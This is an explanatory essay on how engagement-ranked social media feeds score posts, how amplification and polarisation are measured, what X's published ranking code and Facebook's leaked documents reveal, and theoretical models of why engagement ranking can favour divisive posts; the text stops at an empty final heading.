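# Engagement-ranked social media feeds, political polarisation and the case for opening ranking algorithms to scrutiny

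## How a feed ranks posts, and what amplification and polarisation mean

Large social media platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and X (Twitter until July 2023) order the posts each user sees by predicting how that user will react to them. Critics say that this spreads hostile political content, because hostility draws reactions, and that it drives political camps further apart. Many of these critics want platforms to open their ranking to public scrutiny, so that outsiders can check these claims and press for changes where they are true.

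An engagement-ranked feed orders posts using the predicted chance that the user will like, reply to, share, watch or otherwise react to each one. The older chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016. Instagram, which made the same change around then, reported that people had been missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, so the chronological order already determined which posts they saw.

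In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a practical reason for ranking posts by users' reactions. A platform may want advertising revenue, or users who still come back next year, but neither goal helps a computer choose between two posts right now. Reactions do, because the platform can see within moments whether each post on the screen got one. Engagement is a stand-in for what the company wants, and the engineers know it is an imperfect one.

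### The path of a post through the ranking

When a user opens the app, the platform first gathers candidate posts. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026), Facebook collects posts from the user's friends, the Pages they follow and the groups they have joined. X draws on recent posts from accounts the user follows and on a search of the whole platform, according to the description it published alongside its code (X, 2026). In that search, a model turns the user and every post into lists of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

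The platforms then filter the posts. X removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, the user's own posts, and any post that comes from a blocked author or contains a muted word. Facebook leaves out posts it has flagged for breaking its rules. The full prediction models are too slow to score every post while the user waits, so Facebook first runs a lightweight model and keeps about 500 posts. Posts removed at this stage never reach the final scoring, even if they could have drawn many replies.

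For each post that remains, the platform's models estimate how likely the user is to react in each of several ways. X's description lists fifteen reactions, including liking, replying, reposting and lingering, but also muting, blocking and reporting. Facebook has more than 100 prediction models, according to Meta's *Ranking and Content*. The predictions are based mainly on how people with similar habits reacted to similar posts in the past. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record covering more than half a million videos.

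Most of the predicted chances of engagement are tiny. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and even on TikTok they engage with only a little over 5%. The models are poor at predicting what one person will do with one post, but much better at identifying posts that will be popular with many people or within a particular niche.

Scoring turns the separate predictions into a single number. Each reaction has a ranking weight, which says how much it counts, and the formula multiplies and adds:

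score = the sum, over all reactions, of (ranking weight × predicted probability of that reaction)

The probabilities come from models trained on data, but people set the weights by hand, so a company's own choices are easiest to see in the weights.

An example with invented numbers shows how much those choices can matter. Post A is a friend's news about a new job, and Post B is an attack on the other political party. The user may like either post, reply to it or reshare it with their own followers.

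| Reaction | Weight | Chance for A | Adds to A | Chance for B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Reshare | 5 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| Score | | | 0.16 | | 0.28 |

The user is more than twice as likely to like A, but B still ranks higher because its one-in-fifty chance of a reply alone adds 0.20 to its score. If the weight on replies falls from 10 to 1, A scores 0.115 and B scores 0.10, so A ranks first, even though the posts, the user and the predictions haven't changed. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 2. Whether real attacks draw replies at such rates is a question for theory and evidence, but the one-to-ten ratio between the weights on a like and a reply is realistic. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer went through the code with the help of AI, reports that X's published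 weights of August 2026 are 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply.

A weight multiplies the predicted chance of a reaction, not a count of reactions that have already happened, so the table does not mean that one reply cancels out ten likes. Some weights are large partly because the reaction is rare, and a rare reaction with a small weight would hardly affect the order.

Reactions that signal dislike carry negative weights. Suppose reporting a post has a weight of −100 and the user has a 0.002 chance of reporting B. B's score then falls by 0.20 to 0.08, which puts it below A. A user who shares B's politics might have close to zero chance of reporting it, and B would stay on top. The same weights can therefore push an attack down in one person's feed and leave it at the top of another's.

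Finally, the platform assembles the feed. X lowers the scores of repeat posts by the same author, sorts the posts by score and runs a last check for spam, gore and deleted posts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a few thousand candidates are narrowed to 50 and then to 35 along the way. Facebook spaces out posts from the same Page or group, then adds recommended posts from accounts the user isn't connected to, and then advertisements. The platform records what the user does next and uses it to make the next round of predictions.

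Few real feeds follow the formula alone. Facebook also surveys people on whether a post was "worth your time" and trains models to predict their answers. These answers are stated preferences, or what users say they want to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) contrast them with revealed preferences, which a platform infers from behaviour. They note that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking was based on predictions of ten types of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A person can linger over a post and wish it had never appeared, and much of the dispute over engagement ranking is about how often that happens.

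### Amplification, and the trouble with baselines

Amplification is how much more often a kind of post appears in a ranked feed than in a stated baseline, usually the chronological feed. Researchers generally express it as a ratio of views. Suppose two groups of 1,000 users differ only in their feed. In one day, the group with the ranked feed sees posts by a certain party's politicians 3,000 times, and the group with the chronological feed sees them 2,000 times. The ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that ranking made no difference to how often the posts were seen, and a ratio below 1 would mean that ranking reduced it.

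Twitter made this calculation possible for real feeds by keeping 1% of its users on the chronological feed in 2016. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, cite the resulting study of politicians' tweets as an example of the detail needed to define amplification clearly. They also point out that such comparison groups are rare. Without one, someone would have to simulate the comparison feed and guess how people would have posted under it.

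Even with two real groups, the measured amplification depends on what is counted. Experiments at Twitter found that the ranked feed kept people on the platform longer, and people who stay longer see more of everything. If the ranked group in the example saw 60,000 posts in all and the chronological group saw 40,000, the politicians' posts made up 5% of each feed. The ranking then amplified them by half when measured by number of views, but not at all when measured by share of the feed.

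Choosing a baseline is the harder problem. A chronological feed has a ranking rule too, newest first, which favours accounts that post often. An account that posts twenty times a day takes up twenty places, while a weekly post soon drops far down the feed. The rule also does nothing to filter out spam. If a ranked feed shows less of a campaigner who posts constantly than the chronological feed would, the ratio falls below 1, but one could equally say that the chronological feed was amplifying the campaigner. YouTube has no obvious baseline, because a list of every new video in upload order would be useless.

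A chronological feed also reflects the platform's past recommendations, because the user may have found many of the accounts they follow that way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* shows how this affects measured amplification, using a simulation of 100 accounts with interests drawn from the same distribution and a ranking rule that gives some of them an undeserved boost. For 50 rounds, users see the favoured accounts more than they otherwise would and follow some of the accounts they see. When amplification is then measured, the favoured accounts have a ratio below 1 if the remaining boost is small, as if the ranking were holding them back, and a ratio barely above 1 even if it is very large. The followers they gained in the first 50 rounds have raised the chronological baseline, which hides most of their advantage.

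A ratio is still useful for comparing two feeds that a platform could offer, and that may be enough for a regulator choosing between them. However, it does not measure how far either feed is from neutral.

### Four meanings of polarisation

"Polarisation" is also ambiguous. People use it for at least four conditions, and a feed could cause any one of them without the others.

Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and how warmly they feel towards the other. People who agree about taxes, schools and most other things can still detest each other's parties. Posts show out-group hostility when they attack or disparage the opposing side. Such posts are an obvious possible cause of affective polarisation, but a feed may fill up with them without changing how its readers feel.

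Distance between opinions is how far apart the two sides stand on policy, such as immigration. It grows when the left moves left and the right moves right, whether or not they come to like each other less.

People may also separate into like-minded groups and seldom encounter the other side's views, a condition often called an echo chamber or filter bubble. Separation and dislike do not necessarily rise together. A feed that showed users more posts from their opponents, but picked the most insulting ones, would reduce separation and might well increase dislike.

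In a one-sided shift, opinion moves in a single direction. Turning on X's ranked feed may move users towards more conservative views, according to a study of nearly 5,000 users summarised in Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026). Such a shift could matter a great deal in an election, but it is weak evidence that ranking divides people, because if everyone moves right by the same amount, the two camps are as far apart as before.

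### How researchers measure an effect

Researchers commonly measure feelings with the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks for warmth towards a group on a scale from 0 to 100. A voter who gives their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60. If the voter gives 80 and 23 after a month on a different feed, the gap has narrowed to 57. Ratings of 77 and 20 would produce the same gap, but the voter would only have cooled towards their own party, so it is worth checking which rating changed.

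Studies use different questions and scales, so researchers often restate results in standard deviations to compare them. A standard deviation measures how widely a set of answers spreads around its average. If warmth towards the other party has a standard deviation of 20 points, a rise of 2 points is an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, that rise would move someone from the middle of the population to being warmer than about 54% of it.

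The meaning of an effect size also depends on which outcome's spread is used to scale it. Milli and colleagues divide by the spread of outcomes in their participants' chronological feeds, and those outcomes are people's judgements of individual tweets and of how each tweet made them feel. An effect of 0.2 on that scale describes what was in a feed and how readers responded on the spot, which is different from an effect of 0.2 on someone's general warmth towards a party.

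No measure of this sort can show by itself that a feed caused anything. People who choose a chronological feed may follow politics more closely than those who keep the default, or may already have been angrier. Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets which feed. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, even in traits nobody recorded, so a later difference too large to be explained by chance is the effect of the feed. Platforms constantly run such experiments, called A/B tests, in which they give a change to a random set of users and compare, for example, how often those users and others open the app.

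The method assumes that each user's behaviour is independent of everyone else's, which is doubtful for polarisation. Someone assigned to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have learned what does well in the ranked one, and lives under a government that other users helped elect. Narayanan points out that damage to something like democracy affects both groups in an experiment, as well as people who never use the platform, so comparing the groups may not detect it however long the experiment runs.

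## What published code and leaked documents reveal

The worked example above used invented ranking weights, but some real ones are public. Twitter, and later X, published parts of its ranking code, and a Facebook employee leaked a large collection of internal documents. These records come from inside the companies, so they are good evidence of what engineers and managers decided. They are much weaker evidence of what users saw, partly because a modern feed depends on a trained model, and X has not published the full model it runs.

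### Twitter's release of March 2023

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and promised to make its algorithm public. On 31 March 2023 the company put parts of the code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The most useful item was a short explanatory file listing ranking weights. NYU's CSMaP reports in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* that a like counted for half as much as a retweet (Twitter's name for a reshare). A reply counted for as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that drew a response from the tweet's author for as much as 75.

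Twitter soon replaced these figures. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the revised weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Even with the lower weight for replies, a 1% chance of a reply added as much to a tweet's score as a 27% chance of a like. The formula did not distinguish friendly replies from angry ones, so a tweet likely to start an argument could score as well as one likely to draw thanks.

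In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the heavy negative weight on feedback such as "not interested in this tweet", which gave some protection against unwelcome tweets. It also welcomed the fact that Twitter did not seem to predict whether a user would pause over a tweet while scrolling, a prediction that would favour posts people can't help staring at. Twitter did predict whether a user would open a tweet and stay for two minutes, and by 2026 X had added the prediction of pauses as well.

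Twitter's published code was easy to misread. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, mjtsai's blog round-up of early reactions, quotes a reader who found a 30-fold boost for likes, a 20-fold boost for retweets and none for replies, and concluded that replies hardly mattered. Those numbers came from a simpler ranker that Twitter used earlier in the process to find candidate tweets. The final ranking weighted the three in nearly the reverse order.

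The same round-up lists the labels "author_is_elon", "author_is_republican" and "author_is_democrat", which caused a small scandal. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to track how the system treated different groups of authors, and the company soon deleted them. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann is more critical, saying the early code revealed preferences for Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republicans. The labels alone do not support that reading. A company would need to know which authors belonged to which party whether it wanted to bury one party's posts or to make sure a new model didn't. The statistics Twitter collected with the labels might have settled the matter, but Twitter did not release them.

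CSMaP noted that the release also lacked key parameters, the full set of inputs, the trained models and the data. A trained model consists largely of numbers learned from past behaviour. Without them, a researcher knows how Twitter combined its predictions but cannot produce the predictions. Critics quoted in *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’ and akin to misinformation* (Robison, 2023) thought the omissions made the whole release misleading. Musk had also promised regular updates, but apart from early changes such as the new weights, the public copy fell out of date. Social Media Today complained in 2026 that the company had never updated it.

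In *X's Recommender System Technical Explainer*, Amnesty International nevertheless uses the platform's public code to examine the riots that broke out in Britain in 2024 after a triple murder in Southport, when false claims about the killer spread quickly on X. It concludes that the system's design systematically promotes content that provokes strong reactions, often without enough safeguards. The high weight the code gives to replies supports this conclusion, but it does not show how many people saw a particular false claim because of the ranking. X also had more than a year to change the 2023 weights before the riots began.

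### The new system of 2026

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that on 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish X's new algorithm and to do so again every four weeks. The first release followed later that month and showed the system's three main parts. Thunder supplies recent posts from followed accounts, Phoenix finds posts from elsewhere and predicts the user's reactions to all the candidates, and Home Mixer coordinates the process and assembles the feed.

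Phoenix makes its predictions with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. The published code is good evidence of how the model is structured. It shows that the model compares each candidate post with the sequence of the user's past actions but never with the other candidates, so it predicts the same reactions to a post whether the other candidates are angry posts or holiday photographs.

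X announced that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". A hand-engineered feature is a measurement that engineers choose to give a model, such as how often one user has replied to another. The old system had hundreds of them, according to Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm*. The new model instead learns which patterns in the user's history matter.

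X's main 2023 formula already multiplied weights by predicted probabilities. The new system mostly changed how the company produced those predictions, and people still decided how much each one counted. The engineer Bessi, who went through the code X released in May, found a weighted sum of 22 actions with weights for engineers to tune. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, described a sharper break than the 2023 formula supports. He said the old system scored posts by counting actual likes, shares and replies, while the new one uses Grok's guess about what the user will do.

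In January X, citing security reasons, withheld those ranking weights, which Twitter had published three years earlier. It disclosed only whether each kind of action had a positive or negative weight, which is not enough to rank the two posts in the earlier example. X also withheld the trained model and its training data. "We have the code to run the algorithm," Lazzaroni told Engadget, but not the model.

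The next major release came on 15 May, about four months after the first. X included a program that ran retrieval and ranking from start to finish, together with a small trained version of Phoenix, which had two layers and a file size of about 3 gigabytes. It also added the code for placing advertisements and a service called Grox, which classifies posts and looks for spam and violations of X's rules. Outsiders could now run the system, but only with a miniature model whose predictions might not match those of the full one, and X still left out the numerical ranking weights.

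### The August release and the changes since

On 15 July, Musk made a larger promise, saying that X would publish its entire codebase once staff had checked it for security flaws, and would invite outside reviewers to confirm that the live system matched the public code (TechNews 科技新報, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). Hutchinson pointed out that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short (*Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, 2026).

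The release of 13 August went further than any before it. It made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger and restored the ranking weights, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began testing a tool that lets people who post regularly download any labels the company has put on their account or posts in the past month. Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* that unnamed researchers had seen the code in advance, and the company said it wanted people to audit and criticise it.

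With the weights published again, outsiders could compare the two systems. A reply, worth 27 likes under Twitter's revised weights of 2023, was now worth ten. But *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts by someone whom the user follows and who follows the user back, so a predicted reply to one of these posts counts for as much as 40 likes. In a post reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said this "15x boost" had reduced ragebait, but in the code the boost is fourfold.

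The code also contains many hand-written rules. After adding up the predictions, X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author. It does the same to replies and reshares from accounts the user follows, so only original posts from those accounts keep their full score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a third about 44%. These rules apply whatever the post is about, and a reader can work out their effect on a given score without the trained model.

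X has since released changes much more often than every four weeks. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick, who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude, reports that the weight on "not interested" was −43.2 in August and that X had changed it four times by early December, when it reached −55.72. Relative to a like, the penalty shrank, because the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period. A predicted "not interested" now cancels out about 79 predicted likes, down from 86 in August, so someone following only one weight could easily misread the direction of the change.

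The promised codebase is still incomplete. *What's missing* (2026), an unsigned guide to the August release, lists as missing the full Phoenix model's learned numbers, the instructions that X gives to Grox, and several cut-offs for how severe a violation must be, which X replaced with the dummy value 9.99. Onyx Digital's *excluded to reduce gameability* uses reply spam to show the effect of such gaps. X has a language model pick out suspicious replies, and ordinary code then discards some of its choices, such as replies from an account that the person who started the thread has already replied to. Readers can check that safeguard but not the instructions that tell the model what to treat as spam.

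Published code may also be inactive. Mick found a rule that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it had more than 7 reshares for every 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this measure "negativity", which suggests an attempt to limit divisive posts, but the rule is switched off. Another change would stop predicted replies from boosting posts that fish for replies. The last switch for that change is not in the public code, so Mick could only guess that X had turned it on. X also runs A/B experiments on the feed (dicemanorama, 2026), so some users' settings may differ from the published ones.

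### Why code reveals less when a model makes the choice

Suppose two platforms run the same code and ranking weights, but users of one mostly reply to friends while users of the other mostly reply to insults. Each platform trains its model on its own users' behaviour, so the first model predicts replies to friendly posts and the second predicts replies to insults. The two feeds would be quite different, in ways that comparing the code would not reveal.

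A political slant could arise in the same way. If engineers wrote a rule that doubled the score of one party's politicians, a reader of the code could find it. A model could produce a slant without such a rule, or even a label for party. It has a record of which posts a user replied to and who wrote them, and it can learn that this user often replies to a certain group of authors. What it learns is spread across a very large number of unnamed values.

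John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that even the engineers who work on these systems are losing sight of how decisions are made. He called the January code "redacted" and thought it was worse than unhelpful because it gave people the impression that they could use it to audit the system. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, because a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever else its designers do.

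Wiedemann argues that populist and right-wing accounts attract a disproportionate share of reactions through insults and emotional content, so a model that learns from reactions will favour them, and that Musk no longer needs to tell a programmer to do so. This mechanism is plausible, but the January release offered no way to test it, because X left out the part that would contain any such bias.

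Publishing the full model would help even if nobody could interpret its weights. Researchers could give it two versions of a post, one polite and one insulting, and compare the predicted chances of a reply. They could repeat this for thousands of posts and for users with different histories. The training data is harder to release because it records what individual people liked, opened and lingered over.

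### Community Notes, a system outsiders can rerun

X already publishes both code and data for another of its systems, Community Notes, which lets volunteers attach a note to a post they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows it to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. X releases the scoring program, the notes and the ratings, with volunteers identified by pseudonyms. Outsiders can download all of this and run the program to check which notes qualify to appear.

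| System | Ranking or scoring rule | Trained model | Data it learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter feed, 2023 | Published, with weights | Withheld | Withheld |
| X feed, January 2026 | Published, without weights | Withheld | Withheld |
| X feed, May 2026 | Published, without weights | Small version only | Withheld |
| X feed, August 2026 | Published, with weights | Full version withheld | Withheld |
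| Community Notes | Published | Anyone can recreate it | Published |

Wojcik and colleagues (2022) set out the scoring model in *Birdwatch*, a paper that takes its title from the programme's original name. It treats a rating as a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then predicts each rating from four parts:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

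The baseline is the same for every rating. Leniency is high for people who call almost everything helpful, so their approval is weaker evidence about any one note. The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The program starts with only the ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right, and searches for the values that best reproduce them. It assigns similar viewpoints to people who tend to agree about notes. In the basic version of the model, a note needs a quality of at least 0.40 to appear.

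Suppose the baseline is 0.3, all raters have a leniency of zero, and the two political camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. Everyone in the first camp rates a partisan note as helpful, and everyone in the second rates it as not helpful. To reproduce those ratings, the model has to satisfy two equations:

0.3 + quality + note's viewpoint = 1

0.3 + quality − note's viewpoint = 0

The solution is a quality of 0.2 and a viewpoint of 0.5, and the note fails. A note that each camp rates 0.9 on average has a viewpoint of 0 and a quality of 0.6, so it passes.

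Extra supporters from the same camp do not raise the partisan note's quality. If 900 people from the first camp and 100 from the second had rated it, its average rating would be 0.9, the same as that of the note that passed. But the two equations would not change, so its quality would still be 0.2.

A harder case is a note that only one camp has rated. If all its raters belong to the first camp and find it helpful, the model knows only that quality and viewpoint add up to 0.7. It could credit the whole amount to quality. To prevent this, the fitting procedure penalises large values, and it penalises quality five times as heavily as viewpoint. The cheapest way to divide 0.7 is then about 0.12 for quality and 0.58 for viewpoint. In effect, the model puts one-sided praise down to politics until someone from the other camp agrees with it. (These figures leave out the smaller effect of the penalties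 on how closely the model fits the ratings.)

The live system uses several versions of this model and some further checks, but outsiders can still test complaints about it. Someone who thinks the threshold suppresses too many accurate notes can lower it, rerun the program and read the notes that would have appeared. Nobody outside X can run this kind of test on the main feed.

### Facebook's internal documents

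Facebook has never published its ranking code in this way. Much of what outsiders know about its past weights comes from Frances Haugen, a product manager on its civic integrity team. She copied many internal documents before leaving in 2021 and gave them to the Wall Street Journal, US regulators and Congress. Unlike X's code, the documents include arguments among staff and the results of experiments.

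The most important leaked documents concern Facebook's decision, announced by Mark Zuckerberg in January 2018, to give priority to "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family. Zuckerberg said that this would be better for people's well-being, even if they spent less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, reported that staff were also worried because people had been commenting, liking and resharing less during 2017.

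The new formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text, and 30 for a substantial comment. It adjusted the points based on how closely connected the people involved were. With these weights, a 2% chance of a substantial comment was worth as much as a 60% chance of a like. As on Twitter, an argument could earn as many points as a pleasant conversation.

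Facebook staff soon reported side effects of the change. In one memo, data scientists wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that the change had rewarded attacks on their opponents. One party in Poland estimated that it had raised the negative share of the party's posts from 50% to 80%. The estimate is striking because the party was describing its own conduct, but parties have other reasons to post negative content and may prefer to blame an algorithm.

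The documents also show how Facebook weighted angry reactions. *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), in the Washington Post, reports that from 2017 the company counted an angry-face reaction as five likes, the same as a heart. One employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts might bring more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 company data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook lowered the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its researchers then found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content but were just as active as before. This finding matters more than the warnings because it suggests that at least some of the harmful material was in people's feeds because of a weight that Facebook could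 change without making users less active.

Deep reshares are posts that reach people through long chains of reshares, often from an original author they don't know. Part of Facebook's 2018 formula favoured posts likely to set off such chains. Data scientists proposed removing it, which would probably have limited harmful posts, and Facebook did so for civic and health topics. In April 2020 an executive, Anna Stepanov, told colleagues that Zuckerberg, the chief executive, did not want to apply the change more broadly if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the company's measure of engagement.

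Other leaked results are less damaging to ranking. In early 2018 a Facebook researcher largely turned off ranking for a very small share of users. Kantrowitz (2021) reported in the newsletter Big Technology that these users hid 50% more posts and had fewer meaningful interactions. Turning off most of the ranking seems to have given people more posts they did not want, whatever the faults of the company's formula.

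Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Lars Backstrom, an engineering executive there, said that people will exploit any system of this kind and that Facebook had a team to find and reduce the problems. Zuckerberg accused news organisations of using the documents selectively to create a false picture of the company.

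The point about older divisions is fair, but Facebook's staff claimed only that the formula favoured certain harmful posts, which could be true even if political hostility has deeper causes. The complaint about selection also has some force. Haugen chose what to copy and journalists chose what to report, so nobody outside the company knows how many other tests found no harm. Staff may also have overstated a problem to win support for fixing it. None of this casts doubt on what the weights were or what executives decided after reading the warnings.

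Facebook's experiments are the best evidence in the collection, but they tracked only what appeared in people's feeds and how people used the site. They did not measure whether changing the ranking weights also changed how users felt about the other party, which would have required asking them.

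## Models of why ranking by engagement can favour divisive posts

Facebook's staff found that a ranking formula with no term for politics favoured hostile posts. Theorists have proposed several explanations, none of which assume that the company wants to divide its users. Some start from a conflict within a single user, and others from differences between users.

### A user who stays longer than they want to

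In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may wish the host would put them out of reach. A host who considers only how much the guest eats will refill the bowl in both cases.

Their model splits the user into an impulsive side, which reacts only to the post on the screen, and a considered side, which thinks ahead. It treats the considered side's preferences as what the user really wants. After each post, there is a probability p that impulse carries the user on to the next one, regardless of what the considered side prefers. There is also a probability 1 − q that the considered side has had enough and will get nothing more from the visit. Until then, each post is worth v on average. With every post, the user also gives up W, the value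 of whatever else they could be doing.

A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and the user gains v − W from each. In the second, the user has had enough but keeps scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, losing W on each. Adding the phases gives:

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A higher p raises the first total and lowers the second. The table shows this for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

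| Feed | Posts viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds interest for longer (q = 0.833, p = 0) | 6 | 3 |
| Harder to put down (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | 6 | 1.5 |
| Harder still (q = 0.8, p = 0.714) | 7.5 | 0 |

A platform that measures only how long visits last can't distinguish the second feed from the third. If it keeps making the feed harder to leave, visits grow longer until they are worth nothing to the user. The user can foresee how a visit will go, so just past that point they stop coming.

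The platform in this model cares only about its users' welfare, so advertising is not to blame. Its mistake is to infer what users want from what they do, and a well-meaning outsider who re-ranked the feed using the same data would make the same mistake. Engagement can still be informative, because some posts are both hard to put down and worth seeing, and for these, time spent and value can rise together for a while. The model does not cover politics, so it explains divisive feeds only if angry posts are like the chips, hard to resist but unwanted on reflection.

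Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, looked for a gap between the posts young Americans react to and the posts they say they want. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much they wanted similar ones in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality news sources but did not react to them more. One participant complained that liking a single conspiracy post had brought many more.

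The final sample was only 20 people aged 19 to 24, and the researchers excluded four others who showed no gap, so the study illustrates the conflict but can't show how common it is. The threshold for a gap was also low. Participants met it if they reacted to a kind of low-quality post that they had given one coin or none, when an even split would have given each post 1.25. Because the coins were free, people may also have given them to news they felt they ought to read. What people say and do can clearly differ, but the claim that the coins measure what they really want needs further argument.

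### How a minority can reorder everyone's feed

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) examines how users affect one another, whereas the previous model would work with a single user. The platform ranks news items by popularity. A click adds one point, and a like or reshare after the click adds η (eta) more, so η works like a ranking weight. People tend to click on items from their own side and on items near the top. They like or reshare only items close to their own views, and people with more extreme views do so more often.

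A much simpler version, with invented numbers, shows the feedback loop. Every day 100 people visit a page with two items, a calm report and an attack on a political party. Twenty are partisans who always click the attack and react to it half the time. The other 80 are moderates, who react to 10% of what they click. Three-quarters of the moderates click the report when it is on top, and half do when it is second. Each reaction adds 10 points to an item's score, and the report starts on top.

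| | Report | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 clicks | 60 | 40 |
| Day 1 reactions | 6 | 12 |
| Points after day 1 | 120 | 160 |
| Day 2 clicks (attack now on top) | 40 | 60 |
| Day 2 reactions | 4 | 14 |
| Points after day 2 | 200 | 360 |

Most people choose the report on the first day, but the partisans' reactions put the attack on top. On the second day 40 moderates click the attack instead of 20, although their tastes haven't changed, and their clicks help extend its lead from 40 points to 160. If only clicks counted, the report would lead 60 to 40 on the first day and stay on top. The attack takes the top spot at any η above about 3.3.

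In the full model, raising η increases engagement, so the platform has a reason to raise η. Doing so also increases polarisation, defined here as the distance between the average positions of the items that left-leaning and right-leaning users click. In simulations, this distance grew from 1.8 to 2.8 as η went from 0 to 100. The measure covers what people read, not what they believe or how they feel about each other.

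The result depends on assuming that people with extreme views react more often. When Germano and colleagues assume instead that everyone is equally likely to react, raising η reduces polarisation, because most people are near the centre and their reactions move the items they agree with up the ranking.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet, Germano, Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism on people in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. First, 432 Americans saw randomly ordered lists of ten articles, each list covering one event with articles from left-wing to right-wing outlets. They clicked one article per list and said whether they would like or share it. Participants on the far left said they would like or share about 50% of the articles they opened, and those on the far right about 47%, compared with 30–40% for everyone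 else.

Another 1,534 people then used lists that changed in response to earlier visitors. One version gave everybody the same list and counted only clicks. The other added 100 points for each reaction and gave left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning users separate lists, each shaped only by that group. In the second version, left-leaning and right-leaning users clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist news. Centrist users showed no significant change.

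The experiment changed two things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from rewarding reactions. In the team's simulations, separate lists had the larger effect on polarisation. The measured difference in reaction rates is also far smaller than the one in the invented example. In that example, no value of η can put the attack first unless the partisans react more than twice as often as the moderates. If the moderates reacted to 35% of what they clicked, the report would stay on top however large η was.

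### What authors learn from their reach

Both models take the supply of posts as given, but authors can see which of their posts do well. In the example, an author choosing between the two items would settle on the report if the platform counted only clicks, since it would draw 60 readers a day to the attack's 40. If a reaction earns ten points, the attack draws 60 and the report 40 from the second day. An author who tries both styles and repeats the more successful one would then settle on attacks, even without knowing the weights or disliking the other party. Even if no author changes style, those who already write attacks will gain readers.

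The Polish party that told Facebook it had made more of its posts negative after the 2018 change was describing this incentive. The incentive weakens if ten authors write attacks, because they compete for the same 20 partisans and each gains less. A party that needs moderate voters may also lose more by irritating them than it gains in reach, and on X, predicted blocks and reports lower a post's score.

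### Platforms populated by language models

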